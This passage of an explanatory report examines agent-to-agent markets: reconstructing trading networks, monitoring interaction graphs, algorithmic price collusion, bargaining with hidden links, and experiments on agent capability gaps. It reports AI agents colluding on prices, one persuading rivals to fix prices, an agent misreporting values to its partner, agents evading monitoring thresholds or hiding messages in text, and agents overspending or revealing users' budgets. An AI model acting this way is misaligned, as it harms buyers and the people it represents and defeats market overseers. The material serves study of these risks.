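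The final report, published on 30 September, concluded that a trader hedging an existing position had triggered the crash by selling 75,000 futures contracts through a program. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A program with that rule sells faster when other programs trade more, even if they are only passing the same contracts back and forth. The other programs influence it through trading volume, which everyone can see, so a list of who sent messages to whom would miss the link.

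The cause of the crash remained in dispute even after regulators had reconstructed the trading. The US government later accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he did not intend to carry out. Researchers who examined the order book doubted that those orders could have caused it. Even a complete record of deals can establish the sequence of events without settling why they happened.

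The SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail 20 days after the crash and adopted the rule in July 2012. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) explains that, with the older records, regulators could not practically follow an order as brokers routed it, combined it with others and split it up again across several markets. Some records covered only completed trades and left out the time. The older audit trails could also fail to show that two sets of orders came from the same customer, which is the problem of common control in another setting.

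The new system was to cover every order, change, cancellation and trade in exchange-listed shares and share options across the United States, with an identifier for each customer. The SEC gave way on two points after the industry objected. Firms would report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day instead of in real time, so the system could help explain a crash but not stop one in progress. They would also no longer have to attach a single number to an order throughout its life, provided that the central database could link all the steps accurately. Rules for an agent market could likewise let companies keep their own reference numbers if each handoff leaves enough shared detail to join the records.

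Even with licensed firms, the system took years to set up. Under the SEC (2012) timetable, the exchanges had 270 days to submit a plan. Once the SEC approved the plan, the exchanges had another year to start reporting, brokers had two years, and some small brokers had three. Schiffrin, who works for the advocacy group Better Markets, was still arguing against abolishing the system in October 2025.

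In the meantime, the SEC used a cheaper measure. It required large traders to identify themselves and gave each a number, which brokers had to attach to the trader's transactions. The links of the largest participants probably matter most in an agent market too, so an operator that can't afford to record everything could start with them. It would have to apply the size threshold to owners rather than to individual agents, since a large buyer can easily divide its business among a thousand small agents.

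### Where the comparison with finance fails

A bank usually exists for years, while an agent instance may exist for only one deal. Suppose a company starts 300 instances, and each buys once from the same seller. With totals for each instance, the seller would appear to have 300 small customers, when it actually depends on one company. The next month's totals would be for 300 new instances. A supervisor needs the same data grouped by owner before the methods from banking can help.

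The terms of deals between agents are also hard to record. A share trade has a security, a price and a quantity, and shares of the same security are interchangeable. An agent, however, may agree in ordinary sentences to a lower price in return for a longer contract, a later delivery date and a promise to consider the seller next time. A record of the price alone would miss most of the deal. A language model could turn the sentences into standard fields, but its mistakes would become part of the estimated network.

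Financial regulators also know whom to ask, and they can order exchanges and brokers to report because these firms need permission to operate. Even so, *The Physics of Financial Networks* (2021) notes that regulators typically see only the part of the network within their own jurisdiction. In the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe, nobody has even a complete list of participants, so a reconstruction that requires every participant's total is impossible. A payment company could supply totals for its own customers, but these would omit deals settled elsewhere and unpaid exchanges of favours or information.

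### Monitoring the interaction graph

A market operator that can see individual deals doesn't need to estimate them, but it still has to decide what to look for. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, December 2025) proposes monitoring the interaction graph while the market is running. Price-fixing is one of the risks it discusses, but the main one is that many specialised agents could together become able to do almost anything a person can, without any developer having built or tested such a system.

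The table sets out the main things they would track, along with who would probably have the data today.

| What to measure | What it might reveal | Who probably has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Deals and payments between agents | Circular trades, or price-fixing by supposedly independent agents | The platform and payment companies |
| Dependencies between agents | An agent whose failure would affect many others | Deployers, and the platform in part |
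| Use of computing power | One group gaining control of too much of it | Cloud companies and model providers |
| The hardest tasks that groups of agents complete | A sudden jump in what they can do together | Whoever set the tasks |
| Lasting clusters with heavy communication | A group starting to work as a single system | The platform, if the messages stay on it |

Circular trades show why the operator needs to know who paid whom as well as how much each agent traded. Suppose agent A pays B €100 for a service, B pays C €98, and C pays A €96. The three appear to have done €294 of business, although A is only €4 worse off and B and C are each €2 better off. If one person owns all three, the loop has cost nothing except fees and has given each agent a record of successful sales. From the totals alone, the operator would see three active traders and miss the loop. Some loops are innocent, as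 when a printer buys paper from a supplier whose accountant orders leaflets from the printer, so the operator would also want to know whether the loop repeats and whether anyone received a real service.

The proposal addresses access to data by assuming a controlled market. Agents would work apart from the open internet, and every outside connection would pass through a monitored gateway. A central directory would link the key of every agent, including those created by other agents, to a verified legal owner, and a tamper-evident ledger would record the agents' transactions and decisions. Independent overseers would have authority to investigate. Under these conditions, one body could assemble most of the data in the table, but no existing market for general-purpose agents comes close to meeting them all.

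The operator would also have to decide what counts as one point on the graph. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can disappear and start again, copy themselves, or act through proxies and sub-agents. If each restart adds a new point, a group that has worked together for months may look like a series of brief, unrelated dealings. But the operator can't see that a single copy has begun to behave differently if all copies of an agent count as one point. Separate identifiers for the owner, software and instance would let the operator draw the graph at whichever level a question requires.

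Agents may also adjust to the monitoring. If an alarm goes off at 1,000 deals an hour, an agent can stop at 990. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the triggers to change and to remain hidden from participants. Such triggers are harder to evade, but they also make it harder for an honest company to find out why the operator restricted its agents, or to show that the alarm was a mistake. Reid and colleagues list another form of evasion, in which agents hide messages in ordinary-looking text. A graph would still show that the agents had been in contact, but not what they had arranged.

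Very little of this has been tried in practice with agents. Tomašev and colleagues write that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice. The methods they cite for finding clusters come largely from the study of human social networks, whose members, unlike agents, can't be copied. Researchers have more experience with public procurement, where they look for cartels in records of which companies bid against one another. In a small example with agents, Xiong and colleagues traced reviewers' wallets, which was possible because anyone can read a public blockchain. An operator could test its own monitoring by planting a few groups of colluding agents in a simulated market and counting how many of them the monitoring finds and how many innocent groups it flags.

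### Inferring links from prices

Prices are often all that outsiders can see of a market, but prices that move together don't prove that the sellers are linked. Some matches happen by chance. If two sellers each change their prices on one day in ten, independently, both will do so on about one day in a hundred, or three or four times a year. Thirty matching days in a year would be hard to attribute to chance, but they would still have at least four possible explanations: the sellers may face the same costs, use the same model or have the same owner, or their agents may have learned that keeping prices high is profitable.

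Agents can learn to coordinate without exchanging messages. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites earlier economic research in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high just by watching the market, and it calls for agent markets to guard against such coordination.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public authority. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a working paper from 2020, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for stations that had abruptly changed how often they adjusted prices, by how much, and how fast they responded to rivals.

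A station might adopt software because its profits were already changing, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. To reduce this problem, the economists predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its whole brand, since a decision at headquarters is less likely to depend on conditions in one town. They found that adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software, and rose by 28% when both did. The increase took about a year to appear. The version published in 2024 adds a similar result for areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

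Common costs are a poor explanation for these results, because margins are calculated after subtracting the wholesale price. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The year's delay also fits gradual learning. But the economists had to infer which stations used the software and couldn't see which supplier each used. Neighbouring stations may have bought the same product, so the study can't fully separate learned coordination from the effects of a shared system.

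Researchers can set conditions in an experiment that they would have to infer in the field. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, put two selling agents that ran on GPT-4 into a simulated market for 300 rounds. In each round, the agents saw past prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written for themselves. Their instructions told them to seek long-term profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could not message each other, but they settled on prices above the competitive level.

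Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. Agents reminded that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales charged less than agents without the reminder, though still more than the competitive price. The agents also wrote in their notes about avoiding price wars. In the main experiment both sellers used the same model, so a market of agents on different models might behave differently. The market was also much simpler than a real one, with two sellers and a fixed rule for demand.

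Later tests have let agents message one another. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues found in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) that selling agents colluded more when they could communicate this way, and that the tendency varied between models. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while running a simulated vending-machine business, persuaded competing agents to agree on prices. Open agreements like this are easier for an operator to detect because they leave messages it can read. An operator that searches only for such messages would miss the behaviour in the GPT-4 experiment.

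### Which data would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something that the others do not, or at least makes it more likely.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Common costs | Prices follow a shared cost, and margins stay about the same | Each seller's invoices or wholesale prices |
| Shared model | Behaviour changes on the day of a model update, even among sellers that don't compete | Each agent's model and version, with dates |
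| Common owner | Prices stay aligned even when the agents can't see each other's prices | Verified owners and the instructions they gave |
| Learned coordination | A price cut brings a quick response, followed by a return to high prices | Detailed price histories and tests on copies of the agents |

Suppose two shops sell the same headphones, and both raised the price from €105 to €112 on the same morning. If invoices show that each now pays its wholesaler €7 more, that shared cost increase is enough to explain the rise. It doesn't explain why both shops charged €105 before, so the operator would still need to check how large their margins are.

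If only one shop's costs had risen, its rival's matching price increase would be more suspicious, but it would not prove coordination. In ordinary competition, a seller can often charge somewhat more when a rival raises its prices. The operator would need to estimate how large that normal response should be, which depends on how readily customers switch between the shops.

Model updates can help show whether two shops' agents share a model, because the timing of updates doesn't depend on headphone prices. If both agents start rounding prices differently on the day their provider releases a new version, they probably share a model. The operator can also check sellers of unrelated goods, such as a bookshop and a garden centre. These shops gain nothing from coordinating, so if their agents show the same change that day, a shared model is the more likely cause.

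To look for learned coordination, the operator could run a copy of one shop's agent in a simulated market against a rival whose price never changes. If the agent has been keeping its price high only to avoid retaliation, it should eventually learn that it can safely cut the price, and do so. In a second run, the rival could match every cut and then return to €112. An agent that cuts in the first run and goes back to €112 in the second is responding to its rival's behaviour, which a common cost would not explain. The operator should repeat both runs many times, since language models don't always make the same choice, and should use the shop's real instructions, since a single sentence in them can change the result.

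An outsider with only a list of prices can't run these tests. The platform may be able to supply the price histories, but the shops hold the invoices and instructions, and the model provider holds the dates of its updates. More than one explanation may also be correct at once. One owner could run both shops' agents on the same model and use the same wholesaler, and ruling out one of these links would provide little evidence about the other two.

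## How hidden links change a bargain

The price two agents settle on depends partly on what each could do without a deal, and a hidden link can make one side's alternative look better than it is. Suppose a seller will take no less than €60 for a used camera and a buyer will pay up to €100. The €40 difference is the surplus, which the price divides between them. At €80, each gains €20.

The buyer then finds another seller who offers the same camera for €70. That offer is her outside option, meaning what she can get by dealing with someone else. It is worth €30 to her, because she values the camera at €100. One standard model of bargaining predicts that the first seller will now drop his price to €65, and another predicts €70.

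### Why the models disagree

John Nash's solution, from 1950, starts from what each side gets if the talks fail. It then picks the price p at which the product of the two sides' gains over that fallback is largest. Without a rival offer, the product is

(100 − p)(p − 60)

which is largest at €80. If the €70 offer counts as the buyer's fallback, a deal has to give her more than the €30 she already has, so her gain shrinks to 70 − p. The product becomes

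(70 − p)(p − 60)

which is largest at €65. The two sides now have only the €10 between €60 and €70 to divide, and they split it equally.

The other model follows the talks offer by offer. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe a version in which the two sides take turns and each refusal costs time. Let δ be what a euro is worth to either side if it arrives one round later. Whoever makes the offer keeps a share x of the surplus and has to leave the other side at least δx, because the other side could refuse and keep x a round later. So 1 − x = δx, which gives

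x = 1/(1 + δ)

At δ = 0.9, the side that makes the first offer gets about 53% of the surplus. As the rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1 and each side's share approaches half, so two fast agents would again settle near €80.

In this model, a rival seller's offer affects the price only if the buyer would really leave to take it. At €80 she gains €20, and leaving would give her €30, so the first seller has to drop to €70, but no lower. If the rival had asked €85, leaving would give her only €15, so she wouldn't leave and the price would stay at €80. Under Nash's formula, with €15 as her fallback, the price would still fall to €72.50.

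Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connect the two approaches by asking why the parties hurry to agree. They may dislike delay, or they may fear that something will end the talks before they finish. Suppose the camera negotiation takes place in a session that could expire at any moment, and the buyer would then buy from the rival. The rival's €70 offer is then her fallback throughout the talks, and €65 is the better prediction. If the talks end only when she chooses to leave, the better prediction is €70. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, found that the prediction that outside options matter only to someone who would use them performed well against the older approach.

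The platform's rules about who can talk to whom also affect the price. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe one seller facing two buyers. For example, the buyers could have limits of €100 and €70, and the seller a cost of zero. If the seller announces a price to both buyers and both can reply with offers, the price is near €70. If he has to bargain with one buyer at a time, and can switch only when it is his turn to make an offer, he gets about €50, the same as if the €70 buyer did not exist. A seller would therefore profit from inventing a second buyer under the first set of rules but, in theory, not under the second.

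These results depend on when a bargainer can leave. The same survey describes fast "high tech" markets in which a bargainer can leave immediately after the other side refuses an offer. In such markets, the theory allows several outcomes, including some in which the other side believes a threat that an offer is final. Agents that close deals in seconds may resemble these markets more than a bazaar.

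### When the rival belongs to the seller

Now suppose the seller offering the camera at €70 secretly has the same owner as the first seller. Partway through the talks, the owner withdraws the €70 offer. The buyer has no other seller to turn to, so the price returns to €80.

She pays €10 or €15 more than she expected, but she would have paid €80 without the false rival. The deception harms her by changing what she does while she believes it. If she turns down an independent seller's €75 offer because she thinks she already has one for €70, she ends up €5 worse off. She may also stop searching. If another hour of searching costs her €2 and has an even chance of finding a genuine €70 offer, it would save her €5 on average before that cost. But she has no reason to search while she believes she has a €70 offer, and by the time it disappears she may have run out of time.

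A seller can also invent a buyer. If the real buyer believes that someone else has offered €90, the price rises to €90 in the model where outside options matter only when someone would use them, and to €95 under Nash's formula. The seller risks losing the sale if the real buyer refuses to go that high. Because identities are easy to create, both tricks are easy to attempt, and a market operator would have to catch them with the tests for common control.

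Some hidden links connect the two sides of a deal. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for model providers, advertisers and others whose interests an agent may serve alongside its user's. For example, the company behind the buyer's agent might earn a €4 commission from the first seller. If the agent then shows her the €80 offer and leaves out the €70 one, she pays €10 more so that the company can earn €4. Stocker and Lehr also expect agents to move some trade from common market prices to individual negotiation. Such losses would then be harder to notice, because the buyer would have no public price to compare with her own.

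### Concealed bidders

In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to her, since her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. If two bidders value a camera at €100 and €70, the first wins and pays €70. If the seller secretly enters a €90 bid through another agent, the first bidder still wins but pays €90.

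The seller has to guess how high to set his hidden bid. Suppose he knows that one bidder values the camera at €70 and that the second bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from €70 to €110. If he places no hidden bid, the price is €70 and he makes €10 over his €60 cost. His most profitable hidden bid is €85, which raises his average profit to about €15.60. But 37.5% of the time he outbids both bidders and keeps a camera that they value more than he does. The second bidder's average gain falls from €20 to about €7.80, so she loses more than twice what he gains.

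An openly announced minimum price of €85 would have the same effect in this example. Concealment makes things worse when the seller can see the bids before he enters his own. He can wait for the €100 bid and add one of €99. The winner pays almost her full bid, so bidding what the camera is worth to her becomes a mistake. Bidders who suspect this will bid less, some by more than others, and the camera may not go to the person who values it most.

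Buyers can use hidden links too. If one owner controls both bidding agents, the weaker one can simply not bid. With a minimum price of €60, the stronger agent then pays €60 instead of €70. An operator that counts registered bidders would see two in either case.

### Who else each party can reach

In a larger market, a trader's bargaining position depends on her own alternatives and on those of the people she deals with. *Bargaining in Stationary Networks* (Manea, 2011) gives the example of a buyer connected to all four sellers in a market. She has more connections than anyone else, but each seller also has two buyers who can't buy from anyone else. The sellers can get good terms from those buyers, so she can't get a large share of the surplus from any seller.

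In Manea's model, the market picks a connected pair at random, and one of the two proposes how to split their surplus. If they agree, they leave and new traders take their places. One of his networks can be read as a market with two sellers, A and B, and three buyers, C, D and E. Seller A can deal with all three buyers, and seller B only with D and E. With a surplus of €40 per deal and patient traders, removing the link between B and D changes the gains as follows:

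| Trader | Gain with every link | Gain without the link between B and D |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A | €24.00 | €26.67 |
| Seller B | €24.00 | €20.00 |
| Buyer C | €16.00 | €13.33 |
| Buyer D | €16.00 | €13.33 |
| Buyer E | €16.00 | €20.00 |

Buyer C's price rises from €84 to €86.67, even though her own links have not changed. This could happen if shop B started blocking D's shopping agent. C could not find out why she was paying more, and E would not know why she was paying less.

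Manea explains the numbers with a "shortage ratio", the number of trading partners a group depends on divided by the number of traders in the group. At first, three buyers depend on two sellers, so buyers and sellers divide each surplus 2 to 3. Without the link, C and D both depend on A alone, so they divide each surplus with A 1 to 2. B and E are left to trade with each other and split their surplus equally. In a bigger network, the method is to find the group with the lowest ratio, work out its split, remove the group and its partners, and repeat with the remaining traders.

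People respond to such changes too, though less sharply than the theory predicts. Charness, Corominas-Bosch and Frechette (2005), in *Bargaining and Network Structure*, ran 15 sessions with seven people each. One group had two sellers and one buyer, and the other had two of each. Everyone could see the whole network. Linked pairs bargained over 2,500 units of money, which shrank by 100 after each round without agreement. After four of the ten periods, the researchers joined the groups with one new link.

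In theory, a link from the small group's buyer to a seller in the larger group should change nothing. A link from one of the small group's sellers to a buyer in the larger group should sharply lower every seller's payoff, because four connected sellers would then compete for three buyers. In the sessions where every buyer in the larger group could deal with both of its sellers, the buyer's link left the average payoffs of all four members of that group within about 30 units of their earlier levels. The seller's link cut the average payoff of one seller who had no part in it from 1,262 to 757. The theory predicted a fall to 200, more than twice the drop that occurred.

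### When traders can't see the network

*A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks* (Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which 36 people bargained while seeing only their own part of the network. They played 54 one-minute games in which each possible deal was worth $2. Players saw the offers made to them, how many links and deals each neighbour could have, and the best offers available to those neighbours.

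In one network, six players had the same number of links, to neighbours who also had the same number of links. Three of the six had neighbours who could deal with isolated players instead, and these three kept an average of 34.7% of each deal they closed. The other three kept 57.1%. With those shares, two camera buyers whose positions looked the same would pay about €86 and about €77. The comparison covers only three plays of one network, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it shows that a buyer can be in a weak bargaining position without any sign of it on her screen.

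Traders can also be linked by what they hear about past deals. *Communication Networks in Markets* (Gallo, 2020) models buyers and sellers who learn about earlier prices from their contacts. In the model, everyone connected in this way gets the same outcome, which depends on the least connected members, and denser networks get their members better deals. An agent provider that pooled past prices from the buyers it serves would create a very dense network. This would favour those buyers, and sellers might not know the network existed.

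### What private limits cost

In the camera example, both sides' limits were known. In practice, each agent usually knows only its own limit and has a reason to misstate it. A buyer who would pay €100 can claim a limit of €75 to try to get a lower price. If the seller also overstates its minimum price, they may miss a deal that would have suited them both.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that, under any trading rule, some worthwhile deals will fail unless an outsider adds money. This holds when each side's limit is private and independent of the other's, either side may refuse, and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile at all. A subsidy could work by letting the buyer pay whatever cost the seller states while the seller receives whatever value the buyer states. Neither side could then improve its own price by lying. But for the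 camera, which costs the seller €60 and is worth €100 to the buyer, the buyer would pay €60 and the seller would receive €100, so the platform would have to supply the €40 difference, which is the deal's whole surplus.

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple rule under which both sides submit sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's demand, they trade at the price halfway between. Suppose that each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from €0 to €100. In the standard solution, each side shades its offer as follows:

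buyer's offer = ⅔ × value + 8.33

seller's demand = ⅔ × cost + 25

The buyer's offer reaches the seller's demand only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least €25, a quarter of the range. The camera buyer would offer €75, the seller would demand €65, and they would trade at €70. If the buyer's limit were €80, she would offer only €61.67, and they would not trade even though the deal was worth €20.

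About 44% of worthwhile deals fail under this rule. These are the deals with the smallest gains, so traders still realise 84% of the possible total, an average of €14.06 per pair out of €16.67. In this example, no other rule does better without a subsidy. A fixed price of €50, which either side can accept or refuse, gives traders no reason to misstate their limits, but they realise only 75% of the possible gains.

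In eight experiments reported in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, participants captured a large part of the gains and behaved roughly as this solution predicts. Conversation may help further. In *Experimental Evidence on Semistructured Bargaining with Private Information*, letting people raise their bids freely doubled the share of deals compared with a sealed-bid auction, because participants gradually revealed what they were willing to do, though some still lost deals by holding out for too much.

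The impossibility result has exceptions. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that fully efficient trade can be possible when people want a good more as they get richer, provided their private information doesn't affect their preferences too strongly. They also cite earlier work showing that the losses shrink as the number of buyers and sellers grows. This requires the traders to be independent, so if one hidden owner controls all twenty selling agents in a market, it may lose deals as though it had a single seller.

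### What happens when an agent knows too much

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied how much information a selling agent had about a buying agent. They told the seller its own cost and the buyer its own maximum price, and gave the two agents ten rounds to name the same price. The cost was 40 and the maximum 120 in one set of tests, and 70 and 150 in another, so the surplus was always 80.

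The researchers gave the seller one of four levels of extra information: none, a vague hint that the buyer was in a hurry, confirmation that the buyer was in a hurry and had no other supplier, or that confirmation plus the buyer's maximum price. They ran each combination three times, for 24 negotiations, and measured the seller's share of the surplus in completed deals.

The seller's share of the surplus was highest when the seller knew the buyer's maximum price, reaching 56% in the first set and 68% in the second. Those shares correspond to prices of about 85 and 124, compared with 80 and 110 for an equal split. Even then, the buyer kept at least 32% of the surplus, whereas a take-it-or-leave-it offer would have let the seller take nearly all of it.

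Less complete information had inconsistent effects. The vague hint slightly lowered the seller's share in one set and raised it in the other. When the seller knew that the buyer was in a hurry and had no alternative, the agreement rate fell to almost zero in the second set. One plausible reason is that the seller demanded too much because it knew the buyer was weak but didn't know the buyer's limit. The drop could also be due to chance, since there were only three runs per combination. The shares exclude failed negotiations, so they don't reflect the harm to buyers that ended up with nothing.

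### When disclosure helps

The effect of disclosure on a bargain depends on what it reveals and to whom. If the camera buyer learns at the start that both sellers have the same owner, she knows that the €70 offer may vanish, and she can keep searching or accept the independent €75 offer. But if nobody else sells the camera, she will still pay €80, because disclosure doesn't create a competitor.

Revealing her limit is much more dangerous. Suppose the seller makes a single final offer and knows only that her limit lies somewhere between €60 and €100, with every amount equally likely. His best price is €80. Half of such buyers accept, so across all buyers he makes an average of €10 and they gain an average of €5. If he learns each buyer's limit, he can charge just below it and sell every time, making €20 on average and leaving the buyers almost nothing. The total gain rises from €15 to €20,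 and an operator that judged its market by completed deals would count this as an improvement.

More information doesn't always produce more deals. In a preliminary session, Chakraborty and colleagues compared two kinds of games. Deals carried no extra costs in either kind, but in one, players couldn't be sure this was true for their partners. Players closed 72% to 85% of possible deals when they knew, and 93% to 97% when they were uncertain. Uncertain players may have given stubborn partners the benefit of the doubt. But the uncertain games came later in the session, so practice may explain part of the difference.

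A buyer can sometimes gain by revealing her spending limit, if it is low and she can prove that it binds her. If a signed credential caps her agent's spending at €65, the seller must choose between €65 and no sale. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that people have long had reason to delegate bargaining to someone less eager to agree, and that people can in principle set an AI agent's preferences quite flexibly. They warn of a race to the bottom that destroys surplus. For example, if the seller's agent has an equally firm minimum of €90, the two sides lose a deal worth €40. The seller may also doubt the buyer's cap, since the person who signed it can usually sign a higher one.

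Openness among sellers carries a different risk, which is that they collude to keep prices high. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three selling agents with a cost of 10 posted prices over ten rounds and could broadcast messages to one another. The cheapest seller won each sale, so competition should have pushed prices towards 10. A run counted as collusive if prices climbed or stayed high. That happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five when the agents were told to value long-term returns, and three of five when they were also given a patient personality. The experiment had no comparison group without this openness, so it can't show how much of the collusion the openness caused.

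An agent that passes on information can also distort it. Huang and colleagues had one agent report the values of locations on a map to a partner that could not check them. The agent's main goal was the team's score and its second was its own score, yet it misreported 72 of 128 values, often making a good location look slightly worse so that it could take it. A buyer who learns about rival offers only through a broker's agent is in much the same position as that partner.

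Even accurate records of past prices can mislead. Charness and colleagues found that people's willingness to accept an offer depended heavily on what others in the same position had publicly received. If a concealed bidder pushed last month's camera prices to €90, publishing those prices could lead this month's buyers to accept €90 even after the bidder has gone.

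## Measuring what a weaker agent costs its user

Two buyers with the same limits and alternatives can still pay different prices if one has a better agent. To measure what this capability gap costs, a researcher needs to know what another agent would have got for the same person and the same item. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a market that came close to showing this.

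### A market with randomly assigned agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which AI agents traded second-hand goods for 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. After that, nobody could intervene. The agents posted listings, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without asking their principals.

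Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants filled in a survey before learning which market was real and how the four differed.

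Since chance decided who got which model, a talent for picking items or writing instructions can't explain the differences between the two groups.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
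| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two models did equally well. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The two price effects meet that threshold, but the effects on sale rates and satisfaction do not. The price estimates are still imprecise, since their p-values imply 95% ranges of roughly $0.25 to $5.10 for the seller's gain and $0.50 to $4.40 for the buyer's saving.

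The median price was $12 and the mean $20.05, so a couple of dollars was a substantial part of a typical deal. A few gaps may also have been much larger than the average. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking $60 and letting several buyers bid it up, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 in one market and $38 in another.

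Opus's lead in completed deals may have come partly at the expense of Haiku users. The four markets produced 782 deals, so the three simulated ones averaged about 199, slightly more than the 186 in the real, all-Opus market. If better agents had created many new deals, the all-Opus market should have had more deals than the mixed ones. Anthropic also warns that its estimates of the price effects could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

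Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference to the price. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and their advantage was no longer statistically significant after controlling for asking price. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and some told their agents to be nice because they would meet the buyers at work. A market of strangers or companies would probably be harsher. The experiment also compared only two models from one company, and both are now out of date. By November 2026, the Claude range ran from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2 (Osmani, 2026, *Which Claude model should you build with?*).

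In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and agents traded the books for them. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its user 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone with a cheap agent might gain more by telling it what they like to read than by paying for a stronger one.

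### Why the loss stays hidden

A user can see the price her agent agreed to, but not what another agent would have got. If she pays €82 for a camera that a better agent would have bought for €79, she can't tell from the deal that she paid €3 too much. The seller's messages look normal, the price is within her limit, and other cameras on sale differ in age and condition, so their prices aren't directly comparable.

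Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair and the two ends meant unfair to one side or the other. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05, and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. But if the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, deals unfair to Haiku buyers and deals unfair to Haiku sellers would cancel out in the average.

In the survey, people also saw what they had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the four, a comparison users can't normally make. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. If each person had chosen by flipping a fair coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

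This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. With 28 people, the true share preferring Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to 78%. If it were 61%, as in the sample, a study would need about 170 such people to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. The results also differed in which goods people ended up with, and someone may reasonably prefer a worse price on a snowboard to a better price on a lamp. (One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.)

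### Larger gaps in simulated markets

Simulations can pair models that differ much more in capability. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained over real electronics, vehicles and properties. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. Both sides saw the retail price, but only the seller saw the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and the agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

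Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared each unequal pairing with DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself. Buyers with weaker models (GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models) paid about 1% to 2% more, while sellers with the same models received 7% to 14% less. These are percentages of the price, so a seller's profit could fall by a far larger percentage. A shop that pays $80 for something and normally sells it for $100 loses half its profit if the price drops by 10%.

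The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the results probably depend heavily on the properties in the sample. The comparison also covers only 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, so it leaves out any harm from failed negotiations.

The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's throughout the study. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 against a GPT-3.5 seller. Project Deal found nearly equal effects for the two roles, possibly because its participants were all amateurs selling things they wanted to get rid of.

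Some agents broke their users' explicit limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in about 12% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in about 8% as a seller. For most of the newer models, both rates were below 3%. Buyer agents never overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price. The risk was in budgets too low for any sensible deal, when the agent should have walked away, so users with the least money were the most exposed.

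When users had generous budgets, their agents tended to accept the first price within the budget, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest. Some agents told the seller the user's budget when asked, and then agreed to pay more than the retail price.

### Contracts that lose money

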